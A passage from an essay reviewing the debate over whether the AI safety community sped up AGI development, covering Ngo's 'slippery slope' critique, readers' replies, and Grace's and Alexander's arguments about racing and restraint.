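If another group would take the place of any that left, each can truthfully say that AGI would come just as soon without it, even though AGI would come five months later if none of them had joined. Ngo argues that this doesn't excuse them, because if either of two groups would have done the harm alone, both are responsible for it.

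When the groups provoke one another, the fifth to join adds two months to the speedup through its own work and four by alarming the others. If it imagined itself as the only newcomer, it would estimate its effect at two months instead of six. The groups can also provoke others outside the five. After ChatGPT, Google put far more resources into its language models than OpenAI had, and an estimate based only on OpenAI's own research would have missed that.

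Losing ten months could still be worthwhile. If each group also did safety work worth three months of extra time, and these gains added up too, the world would gain fifteen months, five more than it lost. But safety work can overlap even when the acceleration doesn't. If the five groups ran much the same experiments, and their combined safety work was worth only six months, they would leave the world four months worse off while each believed it had gained the world a month. Such overlap is plausible, given how similar InstructGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant were.

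### Ngo's diagnosis

Ngo calls this mistake "jumping down the slippery slope". People think an outcome is so inevitable that their contribution hardly matters, so they contribute and push the world towards it faster. His main example is Altman's 2015 email to Musk.

He finds two errors of reasoning behind this. The first is assuming that one's own effect must be small. That is usually true in a large field, but very few people took superintelligence seriously in 2015, and those who did had unusual influence. Open Philanthropy's $30 million looked like about 3% of the money pledged to OpenAI, but Ngo cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI received only $133 million in donations, which would make Open Philanthropy's share more than a fifth.

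The second error is to ask "What should I do?" instead of "What should everyone in a similar position do?" Other people may copy the decision, or may reach it independently because they think the same way. The five groups above all made the same calculation, so each should have expected the others to join too. Ngo compares them to an investor who knows the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. The investor has to predict what others with the same plan will do, and meanwhile makes the bubble bigger.

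The errors nearly always favoured building things, which faulty reasoning doesn't explain. Ngo attributes the pattern to motives, saying that people in the community badly wanted to make a difference, feared failure, and liked projects that happened to bring money, prestige and closeness to power. Arguments about what would otherwise have happened are easy to distort because nobody can check them. Ngo includes himself in this criticism. When he reread an old forum post that criticised the community's silence about AI companies, he found he had strongly downvoted it, he thinks because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

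Because of this silence, individual mistakes became a collective one. Researchers rarely accused one another of making self-serving arguments, and they gave Altman the benefit of the doubt for years. Ngo calls the result "pessimization", a tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals. The community had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. In his view, it mostly did the reverse, and some of its members became powerful in the process.

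Ngo doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, and he thinks AI may still turn out well. His main conclusion is that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He sees the same pattern in current projects, including efforts to make the US government take AGI more seriously and to automate alignment research.

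As a remedy, he proposes that people decide as if choosing for many others as well as themselves, say publicly which beliefs their decision depends on, and admit it when one of those beliefs proves false. Under the first rule, each of the five groups would weigh the full five, ten or twenty months against the benefits. The rule is less convincing for someone whose choice is independent of the others'. If four reckless companies are going ahead whatever happens, a careful founder who stays out may achieve nothing except a good reputation. But she would have to be sure that the other four weren't making similar calculations about her.

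### Replies to Ngo

One reader offers a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI was weak. A community that worked equally hard on both would then have made far more progress on capabilities, without any special dishonesty. This could explain why so little came of the more ambitious alignment methods. It doesn't explain the decision to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips as well, because that decision was deliberate. And if researchers knew that capabilities were easier, they had more reason to expect that projects combining the two would mostly advance capabilities.

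Another reader objects to the use of Altman's email, arguing that Altman saw a chance to gain power and took it, and so made no mistake. If that is right, the inevitability premise was his sales pitch to Musk, and correcting his reasoning would have changed nothing. The premise would still matter because Musk and many of the researchers found the pitch persuasive.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* looks for a better plan the community could have followed, and has trouble finding one. Its best candidate is a joint promise by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An independent body would run a common set of tests, and when any model reached an agreed level, all three companies would stop training substantially stronger ones until they had met certain safety conditions. In practice each company wrote its own policy with its own thresholds, so no single event would have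 made them all stop.

Getting such a promise would have meant winning fights inside the companies, and safety advocates lost most of theirs. For example, they failed to remove Altman in 2023, when much of OpenAI's staff supported him. By July 2025 an agreement would also have had to cover Meta and xAI, or let its members keep pace with them. The author argues that one must rule out that people had very little power before telling them they underestimated it. If safety advocates need the support of half a company's staff to win a dispute but have only 5%, they should probably concentrate on recruiting.

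The argument is persuasive about stopping other people, which takes power. But much of Ngo's complaint is about things the community did itself, and it didn't need power to decline to found a company, invest in one or scale up a model. It could have spent the time and money on something else.

The most awkward reply for both sides is that Ngo hasn't said what he is comparing the real world with. One reader asks what the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress would have been if nobody had publicly tried to work on alignment. In that world OpenAI might not exist, but there might also be fewer people who knew how to test a model for dangerous behaviour when Google or Meta eventually built one. A critic can choose a comparison that better suits their case, in which the same people wrote their books and did their research on small models but started no companies. That makes it fairly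 easy to conclude that they should have stopped there. But Altman and Musk would still have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in that world, so safety advocacy could still have sped up the race.

Ngo says he can't reliably do this kind of large-scale reasoning about consequences, which is a fair reason not to try. But he also calls the community one of the biggest forces behind AI progress, which is a claim about what would have happened without it. His comparison of what people said they would do with what they did is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on a counterfactual.

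One reader accepts that AI was coming but still regrets the hurry. This reader thinks the useful products would all have arrived eventually, along with the practical experience that researchers and politicians gained from seeing real systems. But by getting them early, in this reader's view, the world lost years of slow thinking that can't be done in parallel. The reader sees inevitability as a reason to care about timing, and counts the five groups' ten months as a real loss even if AGI was certain.

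### Was restraint possible?

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Grace complained that people willing to try designing a perfectly good superintelligence regarded slowing AI down as hopelessly ambitious. She argued that both were very hard, and that it wasn't obvious that coordinating people to slow down was harder.

She also disputed the idea that societies always build what they can. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Scientists agreed to pause some early genetic engineering and then to follow guidelines. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, mostly without an explicit agreement. A Chinese scientist who edited babies' genes went to prison. Investors expect far larger returns from AI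 than any of these technologies offered, but the technologies had economic value, and people still held back because they thought the work was dangerous or wrong.

Grace used a simple game to question whether AI developers were in an arms race at all. Two players each decide whether to spend one unit building a powerful AI. If only one builds and the AI turns out to be safe, that player takes the other's ten units. If either builds and the AI turns out badly, both lose ten. When the chance of disaster is 50%, each player does best by copying the other. Building alone is worth −1 on average, compared with 0 if neither builds. But if the rival builds, joining in is worth −6 and abstaining −10.

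If *p* is the chance of disaster, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is below 45%. If the rival is certain to build, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and abstaining is worth −10, so joining in is better as long as *p* is below 90%. If disaster instead means extinction and each player loses 100 units, building alone is worthwhile only if *p* is below about 8%. But the threshold for joining a rival who is certain to build stays at 90%, because the rival's building exposes both players to the extra loss whether or not the other player joins in.

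As in Tan's model, a player who is sure the rival will build has no more reason to be cautious when the disaster would be worse. But the game assumes a second builder adds no danger, which makes the case for joining in look stronger than it is.

Grace found that speed might be the wrong response even to a rival who is certain to race. In another of her models, the players can also spend effort on safety, and half of one player's safety work helps the other. She set the chance of doom from an unaligned AGI at only 7%, with a further 7% chance that it permanently locked in a mediocre future. The best strategy was still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because making the rival's AI halfway safe was worth more than an even chance of building an unsafe one first. The models' results depend heavily on the numbers chosen, and she claims only that they are better than an intuition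 in favor of racing.

Alexander had argued that August for working with AI companies, and thought the case for turning against them was "pretty slim". He said a campaign to shame them would do the most harm to those that responded to criticism. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, they would lose the lead to companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce. The companies friendly to safety advocates also paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. And if AI researchers came to see safety advocates as opponents, fewer of them would switch to safety work.

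He did take regulation seriously. He imagined an alliance of trade unions, privacy campaigners and conservatives who disliked technology, or a deal in which the three leading companies accepted strict rules in return for protection from new competitors. His biggest worry was that American rules wouldn't bind China. When he told people in AI policy this, they asked whether an agreement with China would really be harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

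Grace objected to the idea that campaigning for slower progress would betray the AI companies. Their researchers didn't want to destroy the world either, and the median researcher in a survey put the chance of AI doing something like that at 5% to 10%. She thought it strange to define cooperation as safety advocates keeping quiet while the other side built the dangerous machine. She also argued that plenty of people outside the safety community could do the campaigning, and that slowing AI by even a year or two would allow more time for opinions and international relations to change, as well as for alignment research.

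Six months after his own post, Alexander had become much more critical. Astral Codex Ten sets out three arguments that OpenAI's staff might have had for moving fast, all of which involve giving up time now in the hope of having more when it matters. OpenAI could build a lead now and use it to work on safety later, when there were more dangerous systems to study. It could use up the easy improvements in algorithms to avoid an overhang. Or it could reach the first frightening accident early enough for the world to respond.

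Alexander doubted that the trade would work. It required a lasting lead, and past leads had lasted only months. It also required companies to start behaving responsibly just when their products were most valuable, and governments to respond sensibly to a crisis. If any of them failed, the world would have lost the early years and gained nothing. Alignment researchers told him they already had more than enough to study in existing models. One said the arguments for speed had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

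That researcher's remark is a reasonable defence of some early work on small language models, but not of launching ChatGPT or founding still more companies. Alexander's case for cooperation is also limited, because he was defending good relations with companies that already existed and had a lead to lose. In 2015, OpenAI did not yet exist as a careful company that a boycott could weaken, and DeepMind's main competitors weren't organised around building AGI.

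Far fewer people would have had to agree to hold back then. Half a dozen founders, a few donors and perhaps fifty researchers could have decided against a second AGI lab without passing a law or negotiating with China. By the end of 2022, several large companies would have had to agree, and now governments would have to agree.

Even the small group would have had to act against its own interests. A researcher who commented on Ngo's essay points out that the community admires Daniel Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI and warning the public. If he had been more cautious, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. The commenter thinks most people can't keep turning down money and status for long, because their beliefs gradually shift until the better-paid choice seems harmless or even helpful. Another reader disagreed, writing that he could probably earn ten times as much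 by working on capabilities but would rather not die.
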